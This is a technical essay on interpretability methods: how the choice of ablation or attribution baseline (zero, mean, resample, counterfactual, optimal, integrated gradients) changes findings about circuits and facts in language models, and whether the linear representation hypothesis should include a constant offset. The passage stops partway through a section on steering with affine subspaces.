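*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) compares the values that researchers use for ablation. In its main test case, GPT-2 completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to" with the right name, "John".

- **Zero ablation** replaces a component's output with zeros.
- **Mean ablation** uses its average output over a dataset, usually of prompts for the same task.
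- **Resample ablation** uses its output on another prompt, drawn at random from the same dataset.
- **Counterfactual ablation** uses its output on a matched prompt that differs only in the relevant information, such as the same sentence with other names.
- **Optimal ablation**, which Li and Janson propose, uses the constant that keeps the ablated model's predictions as close as possible, on average, to those of the original model.

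Zero is the simplest baseline, but it is an unusual value for many components because most models' activations have a large mean offset. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, consider mean ablation slightly more principled because zero has no special meaning for an activation. Zero is probably a more reasonable baseline for a single MLP neuron, since most neurons' activations are close to zero on most tokens.

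### Deleting information and inserting false information

Li and Janson point out that ablating a component can harm a model's performance in two ways. It deletes any information the component's output carried about the current prompt, which is the effect researchers want to measure. It can also insert false information, which Li and Janson call spoofing. Later layers may then respond as they would to a different prompt, or receive a combination of signals that never occurred in training.

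Suppose a component's value h is 1 for half of all prompts and 7 for the other half, and the network outputs h², which is 1 or 49. The loss is the average squared difference from the original output.

| Replacement for h | Output after ablation | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 1,201 |
| Resampled value (1 or 7) | 1 or 49 | 1,152 |
| Mean (4) | 16 | 657 |
| Optimal constant (5) | 25 | 576 |

Without h, the network has no information about whether the output should be 1 or 49. The best single guess is 25, which is always off by 24, so deleting h causes a loss of at least 576. Inserting a worse value than necessary adds a further 625 for zero ablation, 576 for resampling and 81 for the mean. Resampling adds this much even though it uses only values that the component takes, because it supplies the wrong one half of the time.

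Li and Janson prove that no replacement chosen independently of the prompt can give a lower average loss than the best constant. Let L(c) be the average loss when the constant c replaces the component's output, and let c* be the constant that minimizes L. Zero and mean ablation each use one constant, so their losses are at least L(c*). Resampling draws a constant at random, so its loss is an average of values of L(c) and is also at least L(c*). The proof doesn't cover counterfactual ablation, because the replacement comes from a matched prompt and can carry information the two prompts share.

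Like the squared-error theorem for steering vectors, this result follows almost directly from the definition of a minimum. It is more useful than that theorem because the minimized quantity is the error in the network's output rather than a distance between activations.

Li and Janson measured the loss gap, the increase in loss after ablation, for each attention head and MLP in GPT-2 small. The table compares the methods on the task with names.

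| Ablation | Optimal gap as a share of this gap (median component) | Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 11.1% | 0.59 |
| Resample | 17.7% | 0.83 |
| Mean | 33.0% | 0.83 |
| Optimal | 100% | 0.91 |
| Counterfactual | 88.9% | 1 |

For the median component, deletion can therefore explain at most about a ninth of the damage from zero ablation and a third of the damage from mean ablation. The correlations show that the baseline also affects which components look most important. Optimal ablation agrees best with counterfactual ablation, which researchers often prefer but can use only when they can write matched prompts.

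The optimal gap can be small even when the network needs the component. If a component outputs the same vector on every prompt, the optimal constant is that vector and the gap is zero. Mean and resample ablation also give a zero gap in this case. Real networks can depend on nearly constant values, as Phi-2 does on its mean offset. Optimal ablation measures how much the network relies on information about the particular prompt. Zero ablation also detects reliance on a constant, but its result includes the damage from inserting a false value.

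### Damage from any change of the same size

Another way to separate the two kinds of damage is to make an equally large change unrelated to what the component computed. Kousar and Zia (2026), in *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, did this for several image classifiers on 50,000 pictures. They first replaced the output of one block at a time with its average (mean ablation). Then they kept the original output and added the same change with its coordinates shuffled. If mean ablation changed an output by (3, 0, −1), the shuffled change might be (−1, 3, 0), which has the same length.

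In the smallest MambaVision model, mean ablation and the shuffled change lowered accuracy by nearly the same amount on average across blocks, with a 90% interval for the difference from −0.044 to 0.016 percentage points. In DeiT-Small, another image classifier, mean ablation lowered accuracy by up to 4.2 percentage points more than the shuffled change did, so the test can detect the loss of specific information.

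The match in MambaVision is close partly because removing a single block did little damage, only 0.34 points on average. Removing all blocks of one type did 3.7 to 8.4 times as much damage as the single ablations added together, and far more than shuffled changes to the same blocks. The blocks therefore do contribute specific information, but others can largely compensate when one is missing.

### How the baseline affects the search for facts and circuits

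The choice of replacement can change where researchers think a model stores a fact. A common procedure, causal tracing, corrupts the subject of a prompt such as "The Eiffel Tower is located in the city of" and then restores one group of components to their original values. If this brings back the answer "Paris", the group probably helps recall the fact. The original 2022 version corrupts the subject by adding random noise to its token vectors. In GPT-2-XL, Li and Janson instead replaced those vectors with an optimized constant.

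With noise, restoring five neighboring attention layers at the last token recovered at most 20.2% of the lost probability of the right answer. With the constant, the maximum was 42.6%, for layers 30 to 34. For groups centered on layers 15 to 23, average recovery fell from 7.0% with noise to 1.7% with the constant, so the important layers stood out much more clearly. The high peak is partly a result of the method, because Li and Janson trained each constant to make restoring the chosen components as effective as possible. The low figures for the other layers are more convincing because recovery stayed low despite this training.

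Researchers also use ablation to look for circuits, which are small sets of components that account for a particular behavior. To test a circuit, they typically ablate everything outside it and check whether the behavior remains. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) shows that even a perfectly understood network can have two correct circuits. Its example is a tiny transformer built to report what share of the characters so far are the letter x. One connection carries only the positions of the characters, which are the same for every input. This connection looks unnecessary under resample ablation, which replaces the position information with an identical copy, but essential under zero ablation, which removes it.

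Earlier researchers tested three automatic search methods against the zero-ablation circuit, although all three used or approximated resample ablation. None fully recovered the circuit. When Miller and colleagues tested against the resample-ablation circuit instead and adapted two of the methods to work on connections, all three recovered it perfectly. They conclude that the ablation method partly determines which task the circuit has to perform.

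Miller and colleagues retested a well-known GPT-2 circuit for predicting the right name in a sentence. The original study used mean ablation and reported that the circuit preserved 87% of the model's preference for the right name over the wrong one. Other reasonable methods gave scores above 100% or below zero. These included resampling, ablating connections instead of whole components, and ablating every token position instead of selected ones, so the baseline was only one cause of the variation.

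Li and Janson found that, on the same task, small circuits of 1,000 connections had a loss gap 32% lower with optimal ablation than with counterfactual ablation, 62% lower than with mean ablation and 88% lower than with resampling. The circuit that earlier researchers had worked out by hand also compared better under optimal ablation. Under the other baselines, an automatic search found smaller circuits with a loss gap 84 to 85% lower than that circuit's, but under optimal ablation the best circuit of the same size had a loss gap only 29% lower.

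Li and Janson take this as evidence that the handmade circuit was good and that false insertion had made it look poor. This is plausible, but the trained constants might also compensate for missing components, which would reduce the difference between good and mediocre circuits.

### Findings that survive a change of baseline

Some conclusions about circuits stay the same when the baseline changes. Li and Subramani studied circuits for six tasks, including addition, logic and science questions. They found that circuits made of whole attention heads and MLPs are not specific to a task, because ablating one task's circuit hurts other tasks about as much as its own. Circuits made of individual neurons are much more specific. These findings held when they repeated the tests, replacing each component's output with its average over altered prompts instead of with zero.

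The table gives averages over five models for circuits found with two gradient-based methods, integrated gradients (explained in the next part) and relevance patching. Necessity is the accuracy lost by ablating the circuit minus the accuracy lost by ablating random components of the same kinds, as a share of the original accuracy. Specificity is the drop in a task's accuracy from ablating its own circuit minus the average drop from ablating another task's circuit, in percentage points.

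| Circuit | Necessity: zero / mean | Specificity: zero / mean |
|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLPs, integrated gradients | 56% / 59% | 0.7 / 1.6 |
| Heads and MLPs, relevance patching | 11% / 14% | 5.4 / 6.9 |
| Neurons, integrated gradients | 49% / 49% | 29.4 / 36.1 |
| Neurons, relevance patching | 50% / 45% | 26.8 / 30.7 |

The two kinds of circuit differ clearly with either baseline. Accuracy losses under zero and mean ablation correlated at 0.97 for heads and MLPs and at 0.80 to 0.86 for neurons.

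This may be because Li and Subramani compare ablations with one another. If false insertion does similar damage whichever circuit they ablate, much of that damage cancels in the comparison, which can't happen in a score for a single circuit like the one Miller and colleagues studied. The check also covers only the testing of circuits that Li and Subramani had already found using matched prompts, so it doesn't show that a search with a different baseline would find the same circuits.

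### Integrated gradients and completeness

Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan and colleagues introduced in 2017, corrects the errors that come from using the slope at a single point. It averages the slope along the straight line from the baseline x′ to the actual input x, then multiplies it by the distance:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × average over α from 0 to 1 of ∂F/∂xᵢ at x′ + α(x − x′)

In practice, researchers compute the slope at several points along the line. For f = a² with a baseline of 0 and an actual value of 4, the slope rises steadily from 0 to 8, so its average is 4 and the attribution is 4 × 4 = 16, which equals the true change in f. The method also works for the output that levels off at 1, because the line passes through the region where the slope isn't zero.

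Integrated gradients has a property called completeness, which Aghababaei, Nikadon and colleagues (2025), in *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers*, write as

sum of all attributions = F(x) − F(x′)

The attributions from integrated gradients sum to the total change in the output because they add up every small change along the line from the baseline to the input. The single-point estimate need not sum to the total change. For example, if f = ab at (4, 1) with a baseline of (0, 0), the true change is 4. The slopes at (4, 1) are 1 for a and 4 for b. The single-point estimate multiplies each slope by that input's change from the baseline, which gives each input 4, for a total of 8. Along the line, the average slopes are half as large, so integrated gradients gives each input 2, for a total of 4.

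Most modern language models contain many such products because their MLPs multiply two functions of their input, as Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) note in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*. They recommend relevance patching, which needs only one gradient computation and avoids the double counting by halving the gradient at each product.

Attributions add up to the output only if the output at the baseline is zero, though completeness is sometimes stated loosely, without this condition. Aghababaei and colleagues therefore look for baselines where the output is close to zero, in a model that scores how strongly a text expresses agency (the capacity to pursue goals). This makes the word scores easier to read, but it doesn't identify a neutral baseline. Completeness can't identify one either, because it holds for any baseline. In the opening example, y is zero at both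 (−0.5, 0) and (−2, 1). The attributions for a and b are 9 and 3 with the first baseline and 12 and 0 with the second, and both pairs add up to 12.

### Shifted inputs and black pixels

In 2017 Kindermans and colleagues added a constant to every input image and adjusted the network's first-layer bias terms to compensate, so its outputs stayed the same. They argued that an attribution method should then give the same explanation as before. Gradients passed this test, but gradients multiplied by the input did not. Integrated gradients failed with a fixed baseline of zeros but passed with a black image, because the pixel value for black shifts by the same constant as the input.

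In the opening example, suppose the network receives a + 10 in place of a. The input is now (14, 1), and the formula becomes y = 2a + 3b − 19, which still gives 12. From a baseline of (0, 0), the first input's contribution is now 28 instead of 8. Moving the baseline to (10, 0) brings it back to 8. The failure therefore comes from shifting the data without shifting the baseline. This is harder to avoid with internal activations, which have no obvious baseline comparable to a black image.

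With a black baseline, integrated gradients always gives black pixels an attribution of zero, because it multiplies the average slope by the distance from the baseline. If a classifier recognizes a crow partly by its black feathers, those feathers still get zero attribution. Sturmfels and colleagues illustrated this problem in 2020 and tried other baselines, including blurred images, random noise and averages over many training images, but none was clearly best. A blurred baseline, for example, gives little attribution to areas that were already smooth.

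### Integrated gradients inside a network

The original method attributes an output to a network's inputs. Researchers have since extended it to internal activations in different ways, and Arora and colleagues compare three of them:

- **Conductance** moves the input from the baseline to its actual value in small steps. At each step, it multiplies the slope for an internal unit by how much that unit just changed, and then adds up the results.
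- **IG-inputs** also moves the input, but it averages the slopes first and multiplies the average by the unit's total change.
- **IG-activations** moves the internal unit itself in a straight line and lets the rest of the network run on the actual input.

Suppose an input x rises from 0 to 1, two internal units compute u = x and v = x², and the output is uv. Both units and the output rise from 0 to 1.

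| Method | Attribution to u | Attribution to v | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conductance | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1 |
| IG-inputs | 1/3 | 1/2 | 5/6 |
| IG-activations | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Of the three methods, only conductance gives attributions that add up to the true change. Arora and colleagues consider it the most principled and describe IG-inputs as a reasonable approximation when a unit changes at a fairly steady rate. IG-activations also has a clear meaning, because its attribution for each unit is exactly the effect of ablating that unit alone. Setting either u or v to 0 would lower the output by 1, so the attributions correctly total 2, but they are not shares of the output.

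The methods can differ in baseline as well as path. Arora and colleagues report results on a circuit-finding benchmark, averaged over five tasks in Llama 3.1. The score measures how far circuits of different sizes depart from the full model's behavior, so lower is better.

| Method | Baseline | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Single gradient | Mean | 0.15 |
| Single gradient | Matched prompt | 0.08 |
| IG-inputs | Matched prompt | 0.10 |
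| IG-activations | Matched prompt | 0.16 |
| Relevance patching | Matched prompt | 0.08 |
| Random choice | – | 0.74 |

Switching from the mean to matched prompts nearly halved the single gradient's score, where lower is better. With matched prompts, it did slightly better than IG-inputs and much better than IG-activations, even though both of those need several gradient computations. But the benchmark tests circuits by replacing everything outside them with values from matched prompts, so a method that uses the same baseline has an advantage. The result shows that a search should use the same baseline as the test, as Miller and colleagues also found in their tiny transformer, but not that matched prompts are a better baseline in general.

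### Baselines that training makes meaningful

Developers can train a network to have a value that means "nothing here", which ordinary networks may lack. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) argue for this approach in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, which describes Steerling-8B, a language model from Guide Labs. During training, a special mask token replaces a random share of the words, from none to all of them, and the model learns to fill them in. Madsen and colleagues argue that this training makes the mask token represent the absence of information at a position, and they use its vector as the baseline for integrated gradients.

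They contrast this with autoregressive models, including most leading chatbots, which predict each token from the ones before it. These models normally never encounter a missing word in training, so if researchers replace a word with a vector of zeros or a padding token, the response may depend on how the model handles strange inputs rather than on what the original word contributed.

The contrast seems right, and it also holds between Steerling-8B and older models with mask tokens. RoBERTa, the model underlying Aghababaei and colleagues' agency scores, was originally trained to fill in about 15% of the tokens in a text. A baseline that masks every word is therefore very different from RoBERTa's training examples, whereas Steerling-8B was trained on texts with any share of words masked.

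Integrated gradients loses some of the benefit of using the mask as a baseline, because it also uses points on the line between the mask and the actual word. Training used only the two ends of that line, although Madsen and colleagues write that it passes through states the model was trained on. A vector 40% of the way from the mask to "apple" represents neither a missing word nor a real one. Replacing the word with the mask and running the model again would avoid these intermediate vectors, but it requires one run per word.

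A mask also represents an unknown word, not the absence of a word. Masking "not" in "The film was not good" leaves a sentence whose missing word could be "not", "very" or "quite", whereas deleting it gives "The film was good". The attribution therefore measures how much knowing the word changes the model's output compared with guessing it from context, so an important but predictable word may get a low score.

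Training can create a neutral value for internal components too. Li and Janson discuss dropout, which randomly sets components to zero during training. The network learns to treat zero as a sign that a component isn't working, so zero ablation becomes a fairer measure of lost information. They don't recommend dropout for interpretability, because it changes the network that researchers want to understand. Dropout also encourages redundancy, with several components doing the same job, which makes it harder to work out where a computation takes place. Neither dropout nor a trained mask helps with a model already trained without it.

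### Several baselines or one chosen for the question

Reporting results under several baselines is a reasonable precaution when each has a known flaw. If a component matters under zero, mean and resample ablation, its importance is unlikely to be an artifact of any one of them. When Arora and colleagues had no matched prompts, they used zero as the baseline for attribution, tested their circuits with both mean and zero ablation, and reached the same overall conclusions. Reporting several results also makes it harder to choose the most flattering one.

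The weakness of this approach is that different baselines can give different correct answers. In the opening example, b contributes 3 measured from (0, 0) and nothing measured from (3, 1), and both are correct. Averaging them gives 1.5, which is b's contribution measured from the midpoint, (1.5, 0.5), and that may not be a baseline anyone wanted to use.

Heimersheim and Nanda instead recommend choosing a baseline to isolate one difference. In their example, a model completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". Inserting activations from the same prompt in Italian locates the parts of the model that represent the language. Inserting activations from "The Louvre is in" locates the parts that deal with the landmark and its location. The table shows some of their options for the prompt "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to".

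| Names in the matched prompt | What the comparison traces |
|---|---|
| John and Alice … John | Which names appear |
| John and Mary … Mary | Which person receives the milk |
| John and Mary … Alice | Whether a name appears twice |
| Alice and Bob … Charlie | Everything relevant to the task |

A component can matter in one row and not in another. None of the rows would reveal a component that only signals that a name comes next, because every matched prompt also calls for a name. Miller and colleagues suggest zero ablation for researchers who want to include that step, but zero ablation also inserts false values. Averages over ordinary text might be better, since they would remove that signal and keep whatever is constant across all text.

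Choosing a baseline this way requires a precise question and a suitable matched prompt. Li and Janson point out that such prompts can be difficult or impossible to write for more general behaviors. For example, it isn't clear what the matched prompt would be for a model's ability to write a coherent paragraph. In such cases, optimal or mean ablation may be the best available option.

Researchers can also combine the two approaches by using several baselines that fit the same question. To find out where a model represents the Colosseum's location, they could insert activations from prompts about the Louvre, the Parthenon and Big Ben. If a component matters with only one of these baselines, its effect may reflect something peculiar to that landmark, such as the number of tokens in its name.

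## Is the linear representation hypothesis better stated affinely?

The linear representation hypothesis describes concepts as directions, but a direction doesn't specify the point to measure from. An affine statement of the hypothesis would add a constant that specifies this reference point. Whether the constant is needed depends on the version of the hypothesis. One common version doesn't depend on the reference point, and others often contain a constant already.

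### Four versions of the hypothesis

Park and colleagues define linear representation using counterfactual pairs, which are words that differ in only one concept, such as "king" and "queen". They represent each word by its unembedding, the vector that a model compares with its final activation to score that word as the next one. A concept has a linear representation if subtracting the first word's unembedding from the second's gives a positive multiple of the same vector for every pair. The definition doesn't depend on the choice of origin, because any reference point cancels in the subtraction.

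Another version of the hypothesis concerns scores that a linear probe could read. In the same framework, the probability of the next word y is proportional to exp(λ · γ(y)), where λ is the final activation and γ(y) is the word's vector. Dividing the probabilities of two words and taking the logarithm gives

log odds of "queen" over "king" = λ · (γ(queen) − γ(king))

The displacement between the word vectors therefore also defines a readout, which scores an activation by its dot product with that displacement. The score has no constant term, so it depends on where the origin lies relative to the activations.

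A third version describes the whole activation as a sum of feature directions, each multiplied by its feature's strength, and usually assumes that only a few features are active at once. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) uses this sum without a constant term, while sparse autoencoders add a bias vector.

The last version suits concepts with many values, such as animals or countries. It gives each concept a subspace, which is a line, a plane or a higher-dimensional flat space. In the table, L contains the directions that span the subspace, and q lists the coordinates along them.

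| Version | Without a constant | With a constant |
|---|---|---|
| Displacement between paired examples | h₁ − h₀ = kv, with k > 0 | Not needed |
| Readable score | w · h | w · h + c |
| Sum of features | x₁d₁ + x₂d₂ + … | b + x₁d₁ + x₂d₂ + … |
| Subspace for one concept | Lq | Lq + b |

Every formula in the middle column except the displacement depends on the reference point, while those in the last column don't, because c or b can change to compensate.

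Researchers often say "linear" when they mean "affine". Lee and colleagues, for example, define linear representation for a fixed model, layer, feature and dataset. A feature is linearly represented if there are some W and b such that Wh + b, where h is the layer's activation, predicts the feature with an average error below a chosen tolerance. They define it for one feature at a time because general claims are hard to use. "All features are directions" already has counterexamples, and "some features are directions" is almost impossible to refute, since a defender can reply that a counterexample wasn't one of the features they meant.

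### What a change of coordinates preserves

Yao and colleagues compare versions of the hypothesis by asking which changes of coordinates leave a claim true. The most general change they consider is h′ = Ah + t, where A is an invertible matrix and t is a shift. The shift cancels from a displacement. The new weights w′ of a readout depend only on A, but its constant has to absorb the shift:

c′ = c − w′ · t

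Suppose the map x → Ax + t doubles the first coordinate and then adds t = (1, −1), so the activation (4, 3) becomes (9, 2). A readout with weights (2, −1) and a constant of −4 gave the original activation a score of 1. Halving the first weight offsets the doubling, so the new weights are (1, −1). With these weights, adding t raises the score by 2, so the constant must fall from −4 to −6. The new score is 9 − 2 − 6, which is still 1. A readout without a constant could not correct for the shift in this way.

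In a sum of features, the bias vector absorbs the shift in the same way.

Yao and colleagues then sort claims by the changes they survive.

| Allowed changes | What they preserve | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Any invertible A, plus a shift (affine group) | Parallel displacements, dimensions of subspaces | Displacements in two word pairs are parallel |
| Rotation, reflection and uniform scaling, plus a shift (similarity group) | Also angles between displacements | Two concept directions are at right angles |
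| Rotation and reflection, plus a shift (isometry group) | Also lengths | A steering vector has length 5 |

None of the four versions of the hypothesis is stated in terms of angles or lengths, but much of the evidence for them consists of cosines and norms. Computing these requires an inner product, which the hypothesis doesn't include, so researchers have to add one. All three groups include shifts, which leave the cosine between two displacements unchanged, although some choices of A change it. The cosine between two raw activations can change under either a shift or A.

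In some places, a trained model could have had different coordinates and computed exactly the same function. For example, an attention module takes dot products between vectors called queries and keys. Tripling the first coordinate of every key and dividing the first coordinate of every query by three leaves all these products unchanged. But keys at (1, 1) and (1, −1), which are at right angles, move to (3, 1) and (3, −1), where their cosine is 0.8. Models that compute the same function can therefore have different cosines between the same two keys. This particular change doesn't affect the residual stream, so it is no objection to using cosines there.

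Yao and colleagues accept that the geometry of the trained weights is reasonable to study, since those are the only weights anyone has. But they point out that a researcher who wants to generalize has to show that the geometry is stable across training runs.

### Right angles that whitening produces by itself

Park and colleagues choose an inner product on the principle that concepts that can vary freely should be at right angles. Language and gender are an example, since "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover every combination. They also assume that these concepts are uncorrelated across the vocabulary, so learning that a random word is French reveals little about its gender. This leads them to the product

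uᵀ Cov(γ)⁻¹ v

where Cov(γ) is the covariance matrix of all the word vectors. Using it is equivalent to whitening the word vectors and then taking ordinary dot products.

Suppose the displacement for gender is (3, 1) and the one for language is (3, −1), so the cosine between them is 0.8. If the vocabulary consists of the four words above, the word vectors have a variance of 4.5 along the first coordinate and 0.5 along the second, and the two coordinates are uncorrelated. The new product of the two displacements is 9/4.5 − 1/0.5 = 0, so the two concepts are at right angles under this product. Park and colleagues tested 27 concepts in a LLaMA-2 model with 7 billion parameters and found that most pairs were nearly at right angles under the same product.

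Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, object that whitening would produce this result for almost any concepts. If four words in a three-dimensional space don't all lie in one plane, whitening always turns them into the corners of a regular tetrahedron, whose opposite edges are at right angles. The displacement from "toaster" to "penguin" would then be at right angles to the one from "cactus" to "jelly", wherever the model originally placed the four words.

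Real vocabularies have more words than the space has dimensions, so whitening can't make every such pair exactly perpendicular. But random directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular anyway. With 2,048 dimensions, their cosines have a standard deviation of about 0.02.

Golechha and colleagues ran three tests with the published code from *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, a 2025 follow-up by Park and others:

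- With emotion words, joy and sadness came out nearly at right angles, although one would expect opposites to point in opposite directions.
- Made-up categories of unrelated words gave the same pattern as real categories such as mammals.
- So did word vectors from a random, untrained matrix.

The third result is the most damaging because it involves an untrained matrix, which has no learned structure. Near-right angles after whitening are therefore not, by themselves, evidence that a model has learned anything.

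Other evidence in the original paper still holds. Park and colleagues compared the displacements within counterfactual pairs with those between 100,000 random word pairs, using the same inner product. For every concept but one of the 27, the relation between a thing and its parts, the counterfactual pairs lined up much better with the concept's direction than the random pairs did. Related concepts, such as different verb forms, also had clearly nonzero inner products, so the angles weren't all close to 90 degrees. After "Long live the", adding the converted gender direction made "queen" the most likely next word instead of "king". Across similar prompts, it barely affected the choice between "king" and "King".

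The hypothesis doesn't require concept directions to be at right angles. Garg and colleagues show that a feature's probe has to be perpendicular to the directions of the other features, but the feature directions themselves can be highly correlated. For example, if the direction for "cat" is (1, 0) and the direction for "happy" is (1, 1), their cosine is 0.71, yet the probes (1, −1) for "cat" and (0, 1) for "happy" read each feature without interference from the other. The condition only concerns how probes respond to displacements along feature directions, so it still holds after any invertible change of coordinates.

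The dispute also doesn't settle whether the hypothesis needs a constant term. Whitening usually starts by subtracting the average word vector, but the average cancels when one word vector is subtracted from another, so the right angles come from the rescaling.

### The argument for a constant

The case for an affine statement, which follows the reasoning behind the affine editing method of Marshall and colleagues, has two premises and a conclusion:

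1. The zero vector is not a neutral state of the network.
2. Measuring how much of a concept an activation contains requires a point where the amount is zero.
3. The amount is therefore w · h + c, with c chosen to make it zero at that point.

If the neutral point is v₀, then c = −w · v₀. This is zero when w is perpendicular to v₀, even if v₀ is far from the origin. The argument is therefore a reason to allow a constant, but the constant may be zero for some concepts.

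The premises are about how much of a concept is present, so the argument doesn't matter to someone who only wants to rank texts by how French they are or make a text more French. A displacement is enough for both.

### Zero as a special point

The first premise appears to conflict with the network's arithmetic. Normalization divides an activation by its length from zero, so shifting the residual stream changes what the next module receives. The conflict is clearer at the final layer, where the reference point is arbitrary for word vectors but not for activations. Adding the same vector β to every word vector adds the same amount, λ · β, to every word's score, which leaves the probabilities unchanged. Adding a vector t to every final activation adds t · γ(y) to the score of each word y, and this amount differs from word to word, so the predictions change.

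If λ is zero, all words in the vocabulary get the same score, so they are equally likely. That is neutral in one sense, but ordinary text never puts a language model in this state, and a text that reveals nothing about gender doesn't have to make "king" and "queen" equally likely.

Suppose final activations have the form (4, s), where 4 is a shared offset and s measures the evidence about gender in the context. If the displacement from "king" to "queen" is (−0.5, 1), the log odds of "queen" over "king" are s − 2. With no evidence about gender, s is zero and the model gives "queen" a 12% probability when choosing between the two. The −2 comes from the offset and makes the rarer word less likely. This requires the displacement to deviate from the pure gender direction (0, 1). Park and colleagues' exact definition would rule out that deviation, but the displacements they measured were only approximately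 parallel.

A point can be special to a system without being the right baseline for measuring a particular quantity. Absolute zero is special in physics, but doctors measure a fever from about 37 degrees Celsius. The first premise holds if "neutral" means typical of text without the concept, but it is false if the premise means that zero plays no special part in the computation.

### Features that are present or absent

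Some features seem to have a natural zero. For example, "is an animal" has no obvious opposite, whereas male and female are two ends of a contrast. *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts* represents such features as vectors with a definite length rather than as directions. The readout for "is an animal" then gives the same positive value for every animal word and zero for other words. Garg and colleagues also treat a feature's strength as zero in most texts.

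This makes the second premise easier to accept, because the zero level now has a definite location. However, when every feature strength in b + x₁d₁ + x₂d₂ + … is zero, the activation is b, which need not be zero. In a sparse autoencoder, b is the tip of the cone. In the earlier example, where activations average (5, 2) without a concept and (5, 6) with it, the amount of the concept is (h₂ − 2)/4 = h₂/4 − 0.5, where h₂ is the second coordinate. This formula has a constant term of −0.5 and gives 0 for the first average and 1 for the second.

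The constant also appears in work that builds on this framework. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) writes the transformed word vectors as

g(y) = A(γ(y) − γ̄₀)

where γ̄₀ is a constant vector. A displacement between two words doesn't need γ̄₀, but the length of a single word vector does.

The second premise is weaker for contrasts such as male versus female. The zero level could be the midpoint of the male and female averages, the average for texts that don't mention gender, or the average over all text. These can all differ, and the hypothesis gives no basis for preferring one, so a researcher has to choose one for the task at hand.

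### Whether the constant is only bookkeeping

An affine function becomes linear if we add a coordinate that always equals 1. For example, the activation (4, 3) becomes (4, 3, 1), and a readout with weights (2, −1) and a constant of −4 becomes one with weights (2, −1, −4) and no constant. Both versions give a score of 1. Similarly, the bias vector in a sum of features can be treated as a feature that is always active at a strength of 1. If the linear and affine statements of the hypothesis are this easy to convert, they may differ only in notation.

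Results on storage capacity support this objection. Garg and colleagues ask how many dimensions a layer needs to store m features when at most k are active at once. With linear probes, it needs between about (k²/log k) log(m/k) and k² log m dimensions, ignoring constant factors. Adding a bias term and an activation function to the probes doesn't significantly increase the number of features a layer can store. For the bias term, this makes sense if a constant amounts to one extra feature that is always on. Restricting the probes to linear ones matters more, since a nonlinear decoder needs only about k log(m/k) dimensions.

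For reading a concept, the constant is mostly a matter of notation, provided that the researcher includes it in some form. It matters more when researchers intervene, because the choice of zero level can determine whether the edited model still writes coherent text, as it did for Marshall and colleagues' recurrent model. Lee and colleagues distinguish between whether a feature can be read and whether changing it changes the output as expected. Two statements of the hypothesis that are equivalent for reading a feature can lead to different experiments when researchers try to change it.

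Treating the offset as one more feature also has a drawback, because a list of features is supposed to describe what varies between texts, and an always-active feature describes none of that variation. Keeping the offset separate as b makes this clear and prevents anyone from interpreting it as a concept.

### One reference point or many

A single constant offset may be too simple, because the offset depends on the kind of text. In *How are linear representations learned?*, Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026) study a version of the hypothesis that avoids this problem. They use objects with two properties, shape and color. Subtracting the average representation of red circles from that of red squares gives the shape direction among red objects, and the same subtraction for blue objects gives the shape direction among those. The cosine between the two differences, α, measures how consistent the shape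 direction is across the two colors.

They then use the direction from red objects to classify blue ones, after centering the blue activations on the midpoint of the blue squares and circles. If the scores have a normal distribution, the error rate is approximately

Φ(−α‖u‖ / 2σ)

where u is the blue displacement, σ is the standard deviation of the blue scores within each class, and Φ(x) is again the share of a standard normal distribution below x. If u has length 4 and σ is 1, the error rate is 2% for an α of 1, 16% for 0.5 and 50% for 0.

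These rates depend on setting the threshold at the new midpoint. If the threshold from the red objects were kept, the error rate could be much higher, even when α is 1. Similarly, the thresholds of real probes can fail on new data even when their directions still work.

The affine version can let the constant depend on the context, but this weakens the claim. Two averages within a single context almost always differ, so the hypothesis has content only if the same direction appears in other contexts too, which is the displacement version. The displacement version doesn't depend on where either context lies, whereas a single global constant requires the zero level to be the same everywhere.

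Even the shared direction is usually approximate. In an image network that Yang and colleagues trained on simple three-dimensional shapes, α didn't rise steadily during training, and it leveled off well below 1.

The affine form is therefore the better default for scores, sums and subspaces, provided we don't assume that the same constant fits every kind of text. The displacement version of the hypothesis needs no change.

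### Circles, spirals and other shapes

Adding a constant doesn't help if a concept isn't represented along a straight line. Lee and colleagues list several examples, including days of the week, which lie on a circle in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, and numbers, which lie on a spiral in models doing addition. If the seven days are evenly spaced on the circle, the displacement from Monday to Tuesday and the displacement from Tuesday to Wednesday point in directions about 51 degrees apart.

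A circle formed by the days of the week fits in a plane, and Yao and colleagues note that a feature with several dimensions is compatible with linearity. The reference point matters more here, because the angle that identifies the day has to be measured from the circle's center. Suppose the circle has a radius of 1 and its center is at (10, 0). Measured from zero, every day lies within 6 degrees of the first axis, and the angles no longer follow the order of the week. An affine plane with its origin at the circle's center restores that order.

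Spirals are harder to describe with an affine subspace, because one large enough to contain the whole curve also contains many points that aren't on it. Measuring from zero also seems to be right in one case. Csordás and colleagues found in 2024 that some recurrent networks encode a token's position in the magnitude of a vector instead of its direction. Moving the origin would change those magnitudes and could hide the pattern.

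### A comparison of directions, subspaces and curves

*MAXBENCH* (Appapogu, Behrens and colleagues, 2026) tested several of these shapes as ways to steer language models. The benchmark covers six concepts (animals, countries, vehicles, plants, days and years), each with many values. For each value, GPT-5 wrote 100 sentences that end with the word itself, such as a description of the country with the Great Pyramid of Giza that ends in "Egypt". The team estimated each concept's shape from the activations recorded just before that word.

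An affine subspace in this experiment has the form Lq + b, where b is the average activation for the concept. To steer a model, the team drew random coordinates q, computed the point s = Lq + b, and moved the activation part of the way toward it:

h′ = (1 − α)h + αs

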